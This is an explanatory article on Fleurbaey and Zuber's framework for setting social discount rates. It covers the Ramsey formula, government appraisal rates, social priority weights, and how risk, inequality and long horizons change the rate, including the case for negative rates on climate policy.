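# Fleurbaey and Zuber's general approach to discounting under risk and inequality

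## Discount rates and the welfare judgements behind them

A social discount rate is the yearly return a public project must earn for society to be indifferent to it at the margin. Governments need one to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, and they commonly apply the same rate to every project. Marc Fleurbaey, then at Princeton, and Stéphane Zuber, then at the Paris School of Economics and CNRS, argue against that practice in *Discounting, risk and inequality* (2015). The argument first circulated as a working paper of the same title in October 2013, and the *Journal of Public Economics* published the final version in August 2015.

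### Why a cost–benefit analysis discounts

A cost–benefit analysis compares the money value of everything a project costs with the money value of everything it yields. Amounts that fall decades apart can't be compared directly, because a government with 100 today can invest it and have more than 100 later, and because people later will probably be richer, so each extra pound will benefit them less. The analyst therefore converts every future amount to its present value, the amount today that is worth as much. At a continuously compounded discount rate δ, 1,000 arriving in t years has a present value of 1,000 × e^(−δt).

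A benefit of 1,000 arriving in 100 years has a present value of 1,000 × e^(−1), or about 368, at a discount rate of 1%, and 1,000 × e^(−4), or about 18, at 4%. (Compounding once a year, as government manuals do, gives 370 and 20.) The present value is the most it is worth spending now to provide the benefit. If the benefit arrives in ten years instead, the same two rates give 905 and 670, which are close enough that many projects could be worthwhile at either rate. Over a century, the choice of rate can matter more than anything else in the analysis.

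### The Ramsey formula

The standard rule for setting the rate goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey on how much a nation should save. Later economists drew the formula from Ramsey's model:

δ = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, the practice of giving less weight to wellbeing only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. If η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more unit to them, and if η = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Economists also interpret the same parameter as a measure of aversion to inequality or to risk.

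If ρ is 1%, η is 2 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the rate is 1% + 2 × 1.5% = 4%. After a century, people consume about 4.5 times as much as today, so with η = 2 an extra unit is worth about a twentieth as much to them. Pure time preference multiplies that by 0.37, giving 0.018, which is the 18 per 1,000 in the sum above. Without pure time preference, the rate would be 3% and the present value 50. If growth were also only 0.5%, the rate would be 1%. If people a century from now were going to be poorer than we are, the growth term would be negative and would lower the rate.

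### Ethics or market rates

Economists can estimate g from data, though not very accurately for a century ahead. They have no comparable way to observe ρ and η. Some choose these values on ethical grounds, which the literature calls the prescriptive approach. Others take the descriptive approach and choose values that reproduce observed market returns.

The best-known clash between the two concerned climate change. In his 2006 review for the UK government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1% and assumed average growth of 1.3%, which with η = 1 gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus replied in 2007 with a baseline rate of 5.5%, using a ρ of 1.5% to fit market returns. According to a Cato Institute essay on the dispute, the discount rate explains most of the difference between Stern's call for aggressive action and Nordhaus's more moderate policy. Nordhaus also attributed the difference to the rate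 rather than to climate science. Damage of 1,000 a century from now counts for about 247 today at 1.4%, but only about 4 at 5.5%.

The best reason for the ethical approach is that a positive ρ gives people's wellbeing less weight just because they live later. At 1.5%, the wellbeing of a person living 50 years from now counts for about half as much as ours, and that of a person living 300 years from now for about 1%. Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible". Market rates are also an odd guide to how much weight future people should get, since they come from people choosing when to consume within their own lives, and people who aren't born yet can't lend or borrow.

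The best argument for the market approach is opportunity cost. The Cato essay supposes that climate change will do 100 trillion dollars of damage in 100 years and that spending 10 trillion now would prevent it. If the 10 trillion were invested at 3%, it would grow to more than 190 trillion. Future people could then bear the damage and still be better off than if the government had chosen prevention. This argument is strong if somebody invests the money and every later generation leaves it alone, which is easy to believe over 20 years but hard to believe over 200. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also objected in 2014 that no safe assets have maturities as long as climate impacts.

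Each side has a further difficulty. Tjalling Koopmans and colleagues showed in 1964 that a ρ of zero, combined with productive investment and an endless future, can require society to keep putting off consumption for later generations. Kenneth Arrow accepted a positive ρ for that reason. Nordhaus complained that Stern was imposing a private ethical view on the world. But market data don't determine a single discount rate either, since the Biden administration's 2% and Nordhaus's more recent 4.5% both start from the same US Treasury yields. Fleurbaey and Zuber make the more basic point that choosing between the two approaches is itself an ethical choice, because anyone who wants to base public decisions on market rates has to justify using them.

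### The rates governments prescribe

The UK has cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February, built up the old rate from 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 1.0 × 2% for growth. The Treasury announced the cut on 4 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*. The chancellor confirmed it in the Budget, as the University of York (2026) reported, and on 28 October the Treasury revised its appraisal manual, *The Green Book*, to match. The cut raises the present value of a benefit of 1,000 in 30 years from 356 to 412.

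The new figure draws on both approaches. The government commissioned an independent review from the economists Freeman and Groom, whose *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) started from the Ramsey formula with ρ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and g = 1.5%. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875%. They then compared this with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds (slightly over 2%), a survey and foreign guidelines, and settled on 2% for benefits that carry no risk. The remaining 1% is a risk premium, included because most public projects bring the largest benefits when society is already doing well.

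Freeman and Groom also recommended a rate of 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are greatest in bad times, and lower rates for benefits more than 30 years away. Ministers accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Even the February guidance had more than one rate, with a separate 1.5% for health effects and a schedule that fell to 2.5% after 75 years.

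In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out how to analyse federal regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version set a discount rate of 3%, the average real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous three decades, and agencies using it also calculate results at 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private capital. OMB lowered the rate to 2% in November 2023, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 then revoked the 2023 circular and reinstated the 2003 one, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB also publishes a separate set of rates every year, which are easy to confuse with those in Circular A-4. Its March 2026 memorandum (OMB, 2026) restricts them to decisions such as whether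 to lease or buy, and excludes both regulatory analysis and the benefit–cost analysis of public investment.

### The objection to a single rate

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the numbers but used the same welfare model, which adds up the expected wellbeing of one representative person per generation, with a discount for time. Fleurbaey and Zuber think the problem starts with this model. Its representative person has average consumption, so it contains no rich or poor people. A single discount rate gives the same present value to two projects with the same cost and the same expected payoff in 50 years, even if one pays mostly in good times and to the well-off and the other mostly in a slump and to the poor.

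In *Discounting, risk and inequality*, the right discount rate varies with the risk to the project's returns, the risk to the economy as a whole, the distribution of gains and losses, and inequality. Other economists had already studied most of these factors. In the working paper, Fleurbaey and Zuber object that those economists studied them one at a time, nearly always within discounted utilitarianism, and tended to ignore both the uncertainty about how many future generations there will be and policies that change the probability of a catastrophe.

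### Four ways to score a history

To treat these matters together, Fleurbaey and Zuber start from something more basic than the Ramsey formula, a social evaluation function, W. This function assigns a score to a whole history, which lists everyone who ever lives and what each of them consumes. Some histories contain more people than others, so W also has to compare populations of different sizes. When the future is uncertain, W scores each possible history, and society prefers the prospect with the highest expected score. This excludes rules that give special weight to ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unclear. Fleurbaey and Zuber use expected values because they find them normatively appealing for social decisions.

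Here u(cᵢ) is the wellbeing that person i gets from consumption cᵢ, and n is the number of people in the history. A life is worth living if its wellbeing is above zero. The table gives four versions of W, each scored for a world of two people with wellbeing 4 and 16, and for the same world with a third person at 1. The scores use a critical level ū of 3 and the square root function for φ.

| Criterion | In words | W | 4 and 16 | 4, 16 and 1 |
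|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Add up everyone's wellbeing | Σ u(cᵢ) | 20 | 21 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Add up how far each person is above (or below) the critical level | Σ (u(cᵢ) − ū) | 14 | 12 |
| Average utilitarianism | Divide total wellbeing by the number of people | (1/n) Σ u(cᵢ) | 10 | 7 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | Find the wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution | φ⁻¹((1/n) Σ φ(u(cᵢ))) | 9 | 5.4 |

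The function φ rises with wellbeing at a decreasing rate, so a gain to someone badly off adds more than the same gain to someone well off. This is why the equally distributed equivalent of 4 and 16 is 9, while their average is 10. On this criterion, society would give up one unit of average wellbeing to eliminate the inequality. If φ is a straight line, the criterion reduces to average utilitarianism. None of the four formulas depends on the date, so none includes pure time preference.

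Only total utilitarianism counts adding the third person as an improvement, and many philosophers think it is too ready to add such lives. It ranks 10,001 people with wellbeing 1 above a hundred people with wellbeing 100, because the totals are 10,001 and 10,000. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit made famous. A critical level blocks this conclusion but can rank misery above decent lives. With ū = 3, a hundred people in misery at −10 score −1,300, while 1,301 people with decent lives at 2 score −1,301. Average utilitarianism can favour adding a life not worth living. If two people live at −10, adding a third at −1 raises the average from −10 to −7.

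Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore endorse none of the four criteria and work instead with the form all four share, W = Ψₙ(Σ φ(u(cᵢ))). Each criterion transforms every person's wellbeing, adds up the results, and transforms the sum in a way that may depend on the number of people. Discounting depends on how much W rises when a particular person consumes a little more. Fleurbaey and Zuber call this the person's social priority, which is the derivative ∂W/∂cᵢ in a given state of the world. A small project takes consumption from some people and gives it to others, so once we know everyone's priority we can work out whether the project is worth doing.

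The Ramsey formula is the special case in which each generation has one person and future utility is discounted at rate ρ. The priority of someone alive today is u′(c₀), the marginal utility of their consumption, and the priority of someone living t years from now is e^(−ρt) × u′(cₜ). If consumption grows steadily at rate g, the ratio of the future person's priority to the present person's falls at a rate of ρ + ηg a year.

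Under total utilitarianism, a person's priority is u′(cᵢ), whatever anyone else has. The equally distributed equivalent multiplies this by a second weight. In the two-person world, one more unit of wellbeing raises the score by 0.75 if it goes to the person at 4 and by 0.375 if it goes to the person at 16. If an extra pound also raises the poorer person's wellbeing four times as much as the richer person's, the poorer person's social priority is eight times the richer one's. This second weight depends on the size of the population and on everyone's wellbeing, including that of people not yet born.

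## How risk and inequality change the discount rate

In their 2013 working paper, Fleurbaey and Zuber derive discount rates from social priorities. They begin with an investment in which one person alive now gives something up to benefit one person alive later.

### From two people to a whole project

Suppose person i gives up a small amount ε today, and the money grows at rate r until person j receives it t years later. In a given state of the world, society loses ε × Wᵢ and gains ε × e^(rt) × Wⱼ, where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two people's priorities. The loss and the gain are equal when e^(rt) = Wᵢ/Wⱼ. The return that leaves society indifferent is therefore

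δᵢⱼ = (1/t) × ln(Wᵢ/Wⱼ)

The person-to-person discount rate depends on the beneficiary's priority relative to the payer's. Under total utilitarianism with η = 2, a beneficiary twice as rich as the payer has a quarter of the payer's priority, so over 50 years the rate is ln(4)/50, or about 2.8% a year. If the beneficiary is half as rich as the payer, the rate is about −2.8%, and taking 100 from the payer is worthwhile as long as the beneficiary gets more than 25.

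A real project has many payers and beneficiaries, and its returns are uncertain. A sharing rule gives each person's share σ of the costs or benefits. The relative return θₛ is the project's payoff in state s divided by its expected payoff, so a project that pays the same in every state has a relative return of 1 throughout. If pₛ is the probability of state s, the discount rate for the project is

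δ = (1/t) × ln(C/B), where

C = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ σᵢWᵢₛ

B = Σₛ pₛ θₛ Σⱼ σⱼₛWⱼₛ

C is the expected social cost of taking one unit from the payers. B is the expected social value of a payoff that averages one unit. The analyst discounts the project's expected payoff at δ and compares the result with the cost. Unlike the project's internal rate of return, δ doesn't depend on how much the project pays, so two projects with the same sharing rules and relative returns have the same δ even if one pays twice as much.

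Fleurbaey and Zuber show that the project rate comes from averaging the discount factors, e^(−δt), for the person-to-person rates, rather than the rates themselves. As a result, poor beneficiaries lower the project rate more than rich ones raise it. Suppose half of a payoff in 50 years goes to someone twice as rich as the payer and half to someone half as rich. The person-to-person rates are 2.8% and −2.8%, which average zero, but the discount factors are 0.25 and 4. Their average is 2.125, which corresponds to a project rate of −1.5%.

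### Payoffs in good times and bad

To separate the effects of risk, Fleurbaey and Zuber rearrange the formula. For one payer and one beneficiary, it becomes

δ = −(1/t) × ln[P(j exists) × E(Wⱼ)/E(Wᵢ) × (1 + cov(θ, Wⱼ/E(Wⱼ)))]

The expectation of Wⱼ and the covariance cover only the states in which j exists. (This version assumes that the relative return averages 1 across those states. The general formula has another factor for projects that pay more, or less, when j exists.)

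A lower chance that the beneficiary will exist raises the discount rate, which is how extinction risk affects it. The beneficiary's expected priority reflects background risk, the uncertainty about how well off people will be whether or not the project goes ahead. Fleurbaey and Zuber call this "systematic risk" in the abstract of the journal version. If the project's benefit is largest when the beneficiary's priority is highest, the covariance between the two is positive, which lowers the rate.

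Fleurbaey and Zuber consider an economy that either grows or shrinks for ever at the same speed, with everyone in a generation equally well off. If the speed is 2% a year, people a century from now will consume either 7.4 times as much as we do or about a seventh as much. Under total utilitarianism with η = 2, their priority will be either 0.018 or 54.6 times ours. If the probability of growth is 0.9, their expected priority is 5.48 times ours, nearly all of it from the case where the economy shrinks. The table shows the discount rates for four projects, each with an expected payoff of 1,000 in 100 years.

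| Type of payoff | Payoff in the good state | Payoff in the bad state | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1.7% | 5,476 |
| Proportional to consumption | 1,109 | 20 | 2.0% | 129 |
| Only in the bad state | 0 | 10,000 | −4.0% | 54,598 |
| Only in the good state | 1,111 | 0 | 4.0% | 18 |

With average growth of 1.6%, the Ramsey formula would give all four projects a rate of 3.2%. Background risk alone lowers the rate to −1.7%, but if a project's payoff is proportional to consumption, its covariance with consumption adds back about 3.7 percentage points. The UK makes a rough version of this adjustment by applying a 1% risk premium to most projects.

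The numbers are extreme because a century of decline at 2% a year is extreme. But even an unlikely decline of this kind greatly lowers the discount rate. If its probability were 1% instead of 10%, the rate for a payoff that is certain would be 0.6%, still far below the 3.9% that the Ramsey formula would give for average growth.

The economist Christian Gollier had already proposed a way to handle both kinds of risk in a model with one person per generation. The analyst first replaces the risky payoff with its certainty equivalent, the certain payoff of equal value, and then discounts this at the rate for certain payoffs. In the example, the certainty equivalent of the payoff proportional to consumption is only 23.6. Discounting this at −1.7% gives a present value of 129, the same as in the table. Fleurbaey and Zuber combine the two steps into a single rate for the expected payoff and extend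 the method to unequal people and other welfare criteria.

In *Stress discounting*, Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025) propose another equivalent method, which discounts the payoff in each state at that state's Ramsey rate and then takes the expected value. Here the rates are 4% in the good state and −4% in the bad one, so 1,109 becomes 20, and 20 becomes 1,109. The expected value is again 129. They note that few countries have tried to adjust the discount rate for each project's risk. Their method may be easier to use, because governments would need only a few scenarios and a Ramsey rate for each.

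### When the risk of decline raises the rate

Unlike total utilitarianism, the equally distributed equivalent separates attitudes to risk, which shape u, from aversion to inequality, which shapes φ. A person's priority is then

Wⱼ = u′(cⱼ) × φ′(u(cⱼ)) / (n × φ′(u*))

Here n is the number of people who ever live and u* is the equally distributed equivalent of their wellbeing. The numerator is higher for poorer people. φ′(u*) falls as society becomes better off, so an equally poor person has a higher priority in a prosperous history than in a miserable one.

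People's relative position can reverse the effect of background risk. People living a century from now will be poor compared with nearly everyone who comes after them if the economy grows for ever, but rich compared with their descendants if it shrinks for ever. When history is long enough, their relative poverty under growth outweighs their higher consumption, so they have higher priority in the good state, where the economy grows.

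Suppose η is 2, φ(u) is −u²/2 (utility is negative here, so φ still rises with wellbeing), and a new generation arrives every year. Under Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula, the turning point comes when history is about six times as long as the project. If history lasts 1,000 years, people living 100 years from now have about 3,000 times as much priority in the good state as in the bad one. The discount rate is 6% for a certain payoff, 5.9% for a payoff proportional to consumption, and about 14% for insurance against decline, which pays only in the bad state. Insurance had the lowest rate of the three under total utilitarianism. Even if history lasts only 300 years, which is too short for the reversal, the rate for a certain payoff is 2.2% rather than −1.7%.

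In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) use this mechanism to challenge Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Weitzman argued in 2009 that if the probability of a catastrophe falls too slowly as its severity increases, expected marginal utility can be infinite, and society should then give absolute priority to future consumption. In their counterexample, the growth rate is equally likely to take any value between a catastrophic minimum and a best case. If φ is logarithmic, η is below 1 and the history is long enough, the discount rate approaches the best-case growth rate as the minimum gets worse, so catastrophes have almost no influence on it.

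A criterion that makes disaster protection worth so little is hard to accept. Fleurbaey and Zuber concede that the result "may seem disturbing", but they reply that most policies affect many people. Flood protection, for example, helps a larger number of badly-off people in a disaster than a new transport link would in good times, which may make it more valuable. This reply works well for disasters that hit part of a population in a world that is otherwise doing fine, but not for the example of permanent decline, where everyone in the generation is poor in the bad state and the rate for helping them is still 14%.

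### Who pays and who gains

The examples so far treated everyone in a generation as equally well off. When people differ, and there is no uncertainty, Fleurbaey and Zuber split the discount rate into three terms:

δ = υ × (growth rate of average consumption) + υ × (growth rate of equality) − (1/t) × ln(R/P)

Under total utilitarianism, υ equals η, and it is higher for criteria that give badly-off people extra weight. The measure of equality is 1 when everyone in a generation consumes the same amount and approaches 0 as one person takes everything. P is the average priority of the payers, weighted by their shares of the cost, relative to the average priority of their whole generation. R is the same measure for the recipients. The discount rate rises when the poor pay more than their share, which puts P above 1, and falls when they gain more than their share, which puts R above 1.

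Suppose η = 2 and there are two people today, who consume 1 and 2, and two people in 50 years. In every row of the table, average consumption doubles. In the first three rows, the people in each generation share costs or benefits equally.

| Consumption in 50 years, and who pays and gains | Average growth | Change in equality | Sharing of costs and benefits | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
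| 2 and 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 3 and 3 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.5% |
| 2 and 4; the richer person pays and the poorer gains | 2.8 | 0 | −2.8 | 0% |
| 2 and 4; the poorer person pays and the richer gains | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 5.5% |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Rising inequality lowers the discount rate because it leaves some future people in great need of the payoff. Their need is a reason to invest only if the payoff reaches them. In the second row, the rate would be 5.5% instead of 0.4% if the richer person received the whole payoff.

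In practice, whether inequality raises or lowers the discount rate depends on whose inequality we measure. Emmerling (2018), in *Discounting and intragenerational equity*, found that the global discount rate should be about twice what the Ramsey formula gives, because economists expect poor countries to catch up with rich ones. Inequality within countries tends to increase, which lowers their rates. The numerical examples in *Intergenerational Discounting with Intragenerational Inequality in Consumption and the Environment* also produce lower rates, by 1–3%, when they include population change and unequal access to environmental amenities.

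A low discount rate doesn't mean that society favours the young over the old. Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, shows that whom society favours depends on which young and old people we compare, since people of the same age differ in assets, earnings and health. In one of Buhai's examples, an extra unit of resources is worth 6 to society if it goes to an old person, 8 if it goes to one young person, and 4 if it goes to another young person of the same age as the first.

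### Discount rates and equity weights

The more common way to allow for inequality is to leave the discount rate unchanged and multiply each person's costs and benefits by an equity weight, which is higher for poorer people. The two methods can give the same answer. Suppose that, as in the fourth row above, the richer person pays 100 and the poorer person in the next generation receives 100. Compared with the average priority in their own generation, the payer's weight is 0.4 and the recipient's is 1.6. The weighted cost is 40, and the weighted benefit of 160, discounted at 2.8% for 50 years, is also 40. The project just breaks even, as it does without weights at a discount rate of 0%. An analyst who used both the 0% rate and the weights would count inequality twice.

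Equity weights need a reference person. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, give a formula for climate damage in which someone who consumes c has a weight of (c*/c)^η, where c* is the reference person's consumption. If η is 2, choosing a reference person who consumes ten times as much makes every weight 100 times as large. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that estimates differed by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region. Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula avoids this arbitrary choice because it compares the beneficiaries with the people who pay. The analyst then has to find out who pays, which is often difficult for a policy funded by general taxation.

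Few economists who estimate climate damage use equity weights. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies and found equity weights in fewer than 5% of papers published between 2020 and 2025. They note that it is inconsistent to discount damage to future people because they will be richer while ignoring differences in income between people alive at the same time. An overview article, *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, leaves out the relation between weights and discounting for lack of space. Fleurbaey and Zuber's formulas help to fill this gap.

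Some economists would leave distribution to the tax system and judge projects by their total costs and benefits. This is reasonable if the government actually compensates the people who lose out, in which case the sharing rules should describe costs and benefits after compensation. If the government doesn't compensate them, judging a project by its totals wrongly assumes that it does.

### Expected utility and social mobility

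All these formulas assume that society ranks prospects by their expected scores. Berger and Emmerling (2017), in *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents*, show that it matters whether we combine people's outcomes before or after averaging over states. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 1 and which gets 0. If we average over states first, each person expects 0.5 and there is no inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead score each result of the toss before averaging. One person then always ends up with nothing, and the coin toss is no better than choosing the winner directly.

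Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, describe a related problem with mobility between generations. In their example, an older and a younger generation each have wealth of 0 or 1. Under policy p, both are rich or both are poor, with equal probability. Under policy q, exactly one is rich, with equal chances for each. Policy r is an even mixture of p and q, so the two generations' wealth levels are independent. Someone who cares about mobility may prefer r to both p and q. An expected-utility criterion can't rank the policies this way, because r's score is always halfway between the other two. If wellbeing equals wealth and φ is the square root, the equally distributed equivalent gives p a score of 0.5, r 0.375 and q 0.25.

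Ke and Zhang show that a recursive rule can rank r first. Such a rule evaluates the younger generation's prospects separately for each level of the older generation's wealth. One such rule adds the older generation's wealth to the square root of the younger generation's expected wealth given the older generation's wealth. Under this rule, p and q score 1 on average, and r scores 1.21.

Fleurbaey and Zuber accept that expected utility leaves out fairness in people's chances. They still use expected utility because it makes decisions consistent over time, so a plan society chooses in advance doesn't look wrong later just because some uncertainty has gone. They also object that a well-known family of recursive models can violate monotonicity, roughly in the sense that making things better in every state can lower the score.

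The rule that puts r first can lower the score when a change makes some people better off and nobody worse off in any state. Suppose we change r by giving the older generation an extra 0.02 whenever the younger generation will be rich, and an extra 0.01 whenever it will be poor. The score falls from 1.21 to 1.015 because what the younger generation will have can now be inferred from the older generation's exact wealth. Any continuous rule of this form that ranks r above both p and q has the same flaw, which is a strong reason not to base public decisions on one.

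Expected utility could still take account of mobility if each person's utility included a measure of the chances they had, a possibility Fleurbaey and Zuber allow for. This would complicate the discount rate, because a person's priority in one state would then depend on what might have happened in the others.

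## The very distant future and the chance of extinction

To use Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula, an analyst needs to know what everyone will consume in each possible future, how likely each future is, and who will pay and who will gain. Nobody knows these things about the year 2500. Fleurbaey and Zuber show in the working paper that most of this information matters less as the horizon grows.

### Which futures matter in the long run

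A project's discount rate equals the growth rate of its expected payoff minus the growth rate of its expected social value, measured in the payers' consumption. Both expected values are sums over possible futures, and the fastest-growing term eventually dominates each sum. Suppose an investment grows at 4% a year with probability 0.01 and at 2% otherwise. Its expected payoff grows by an average of 2.1% a year over a century, 3.5% over 1,000 years and 3.9% over 5,000. Multiplying the larger payoff by its probability of 0.01 lowers its average growth by 4.6 percentage points a year over a century, but by less than 0.1 over 5,000 years. A beneficiary's small share of the payoff likewise has almost no effect on average growth over a long enough period.

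Proposition 4 in the working paper applies this reasoning to both growth rates. As the horizon grows, the discount rate approaches

δ = max rₛ − max (rₛ − δₛ)

Here rₛ is the project's return in state s, and δₛ is the person-to-person discount rate from the worst-off payer to the worst-off beneficiary in that state. The first term is the highest possible return. The second is the highest return net of the worst-off-to-worst-off rate. (This version assumes that the same payer has the highest priority in every state.)

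In the previous section's example, the economy grows or shrinks by 2% a year for ever. Under total utilitarianism with η = 2, the person-to-person rate is 4% in the good state and −4% in the bad one. A payoff proportional to consumption has returns of 2% and −2%, so its net returns are −2% and 2%. Its discount rate approaches the highest return minus the highest net return, which is 2% − 2% = 0%. The rate for a certain payoff approaches −4%. The two rates at 100 years, 2.0% and −1.7%, depended on the 10% probability of decline, but these limits do not.

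Fleurbaey and Zuber had already found in *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (2012) that the long-run discount rate is close to the rate that would apply if only poor people paid and gained. They illustrated this with RICE-2010, a model of the climate and the world economy.

### Weitzman's lowest rate and Gollier's highest

Economists had earlier reached opposite conclusions about the discount rate for the distant future. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 4%, with equal probability. In 1998, Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the present values. A payoff of 1,000 in 100 years is worth 368 or 18 today, and the average of 193 corresponds to a rate of 1.6%. Over 500 years the rate is 1.1%, and it keeps falling towards the lowest possible rate over longer periods. In 2004, Christian Gollier averaged future values instead. One unit invested for 100 years grows to 2.7 or 54.6, and the average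 corresponds to a rate of 3.4%. Over 500 years the rate is 3.9%, and it keeps rising towards the highest possible rate.

Gollier and Hammitt (2014), in *The long run discount rate controversy*, describe how Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle. Both calculations had left out how much people value extra consumption in each state. When payoffs are weighted by marginal utility, the two methods agree, and the rate for certain payoffs is lower at longer horizons, as Weitzman had recommended. This decline depends on high or low growth persisting, as it does in their model. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the rate would be the same at every horizon.

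Proposition 4 gives both results as special cases, suited to different projects, when there is no inequality within generations. If the project's return is certain, it cancels out of the formula and leaves the lowest person-to-person rate, as in Weitzman's argument. If the return in each state equals the discount rate in that state, every net return is zero and the formula leaves the highest possible return, as in Gollier's.

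### How long the long run is

Proposition 4 depends heavily on its assumption that every future person receives at least some minimum share of the payoff. Suppose η is 2, the poor always consume 1, and the rich start by consuming 5, which grows by 1.5% a year. If the whole payoff goes to the rich, the discount rate approaches 3%. If the poor get a millionth of it, the rate approaches 0%, although it takes about 350 years for their share to be worth as much to society as the rest. The limit is therefore an unreliable guide for the many real projects that never reach the poorest people.

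Convergence can also be very slow. Fleurbaey and Zuber's worst-case bound on the error depends on the logarithms of the smallest shares and probabilities. If the smallest share multiplied by the smallest probability is 10⁻¹², the error can be as large as 27.6/t, and this bound takes about 3,000 years to fall below one percentage point. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that the consequences relevant to a decision may come well before then.

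Their Example 4 converges faster. It has equal numbers of rich and poor people, and the rich initially consume five times as much as the poor. With probability 0.9, the consumption of the rich grows by 1.5% a year and that of the poor by 1.3%. With probability 0.1, nobody's consumption ever grows. The criterion is total utilitarianism with η = 2, and everyone shares costs and benefits equally. The limit is 0% for all three investments in the table.

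| Horizon | Pays only if consumption stagnates | Return 1 point higher under stagnation | Same return in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 100 years | 0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 200 years | 0% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 500 years | 0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Present value of 1,000 in 500 years | 1,000 | 943 | 100 |

(The working paper prints the rates for the second investment with a minus sign, but its own assumptions give these positive rates.)

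Even a small error in the discount rate can cause a large error in the present value. At the limiting rate of 0%, a payoff of 1,000 in 500 years would be worth 1,000 today. For the third investment, the same payoff is worth only 100, because nearly all its social value comes from the 10% chance of stagnation. The present value stays at 100 even if the payoff arrives much later, although the discount rate keeps approaching zero.

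By Proposition 5, the present value of a project approaches a constant times an exponential that grows at the highest net return. The constant depends on the probabilities of the states that dominate in the long run and on the shares of the people who dominate in those states. The result requires their net returns to stay ahead of all others by a fixed margin. The worst case for the worst-off may be enough to estimate a discount rate for the distant future, but deciding how much to spend also requires these probabilities and shares.

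### A negative rate for climate policy

*Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2013) responds to the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach, who wanted to discount climate policies at the market rate of return to account for opportunity costs. Posner and Weisbach accepted that we might need ethics to decide how much to invest for the future. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that a rate based on social welfare accounts for opportunity costs and also determines how much to invest.

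Fleurbaey and Zuber give three reasons why this rate may be negative. Future growth is uncertain, so future generations may be poor. Climate policies bring greater returns in bad climate scenarios. Their benefits may also go mainly to the poorest populations, if those are the most vulnerable. Under Proposition 4, if the policy's return is highest in the state where the worst-off are poorest, the long-run rate is the worst-off-to-worst-off rate in that state. That rate is negative if those people are poorer than today's poorest payers.

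The second reason is the most disputed. As Gollier and Hammitt explain, if the main uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to emissions, a strong response both lowers consumption and makes earlier emission cuts more valuable. But if the main uncertainty is economic growth, the benefits may be greatest when people are rich. William Nordhaus found in simulations that the hottest futures tended to be richer. In *Evaluation of long-dated investments under uncertain growth trend, volatility and catastrophes*, Gollier (2012) also concludes that the benefits of climate policy rise with consumption strongly enough for the policy's discount rate to increase with the horizon.

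This disagreement can change the sign of the discount rate. Suppose the rate between the worst-off people today and the worst-off people in the future is 4% in a good future and −1% in a bad one. If climate policy returns at least as much in the bad future as in the good one, its long-run discount rate is −1%. If it returns three percentage points more in the good future, the rate is 2%.

A negative rate also can't last forever unless the worst-off keep getting poorer. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, points out that hundreds of millions of people already live close to the minimum they need to survive, so the worst-off can hardly become poorer, even in the worst case. He compares two transfers, one arriving in 50 years and the other in 100, to people who consume half as much as the payer. If η is 1, the discount rates are −1.4% and −0.7%. Yet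 both transfers are worth twice what they cost, because the recipients are equally poor.

Tarsney concludes that the discount rate is not useful here, and he is right that consumption, rather than the date, matters in this example. Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula gives the correct answer, but only because the analyst has already worked out everyone's priority. The case for a negative rate is strongest over decades or a few centuries. Applying a rate of −1.4% from a 50-year project to one lasting 1,000 years would be a mistake, because it would multiply benefits by more than a million.

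### Why market rates suit short projects

Fleurbaey and Zuber accept that market rates, which reflect choices within people's own lives, are useful over a decade or two, when many of the people who pay for a project also benefit from it.

In the working paper's model of overlapping generations, people live for several periods, and the person-to-person discount rate has two parts. One comes from people's own discount rates over their lives, and the other from a birth discount rate, which compares two people at the start of their lives. The weight on the birth discount rate is the time between the births of the payer and the beneficiary, divided by the length of the project. If the payer and the beneficiary are the same person, this weight is zero, and society uses that person's own rate.

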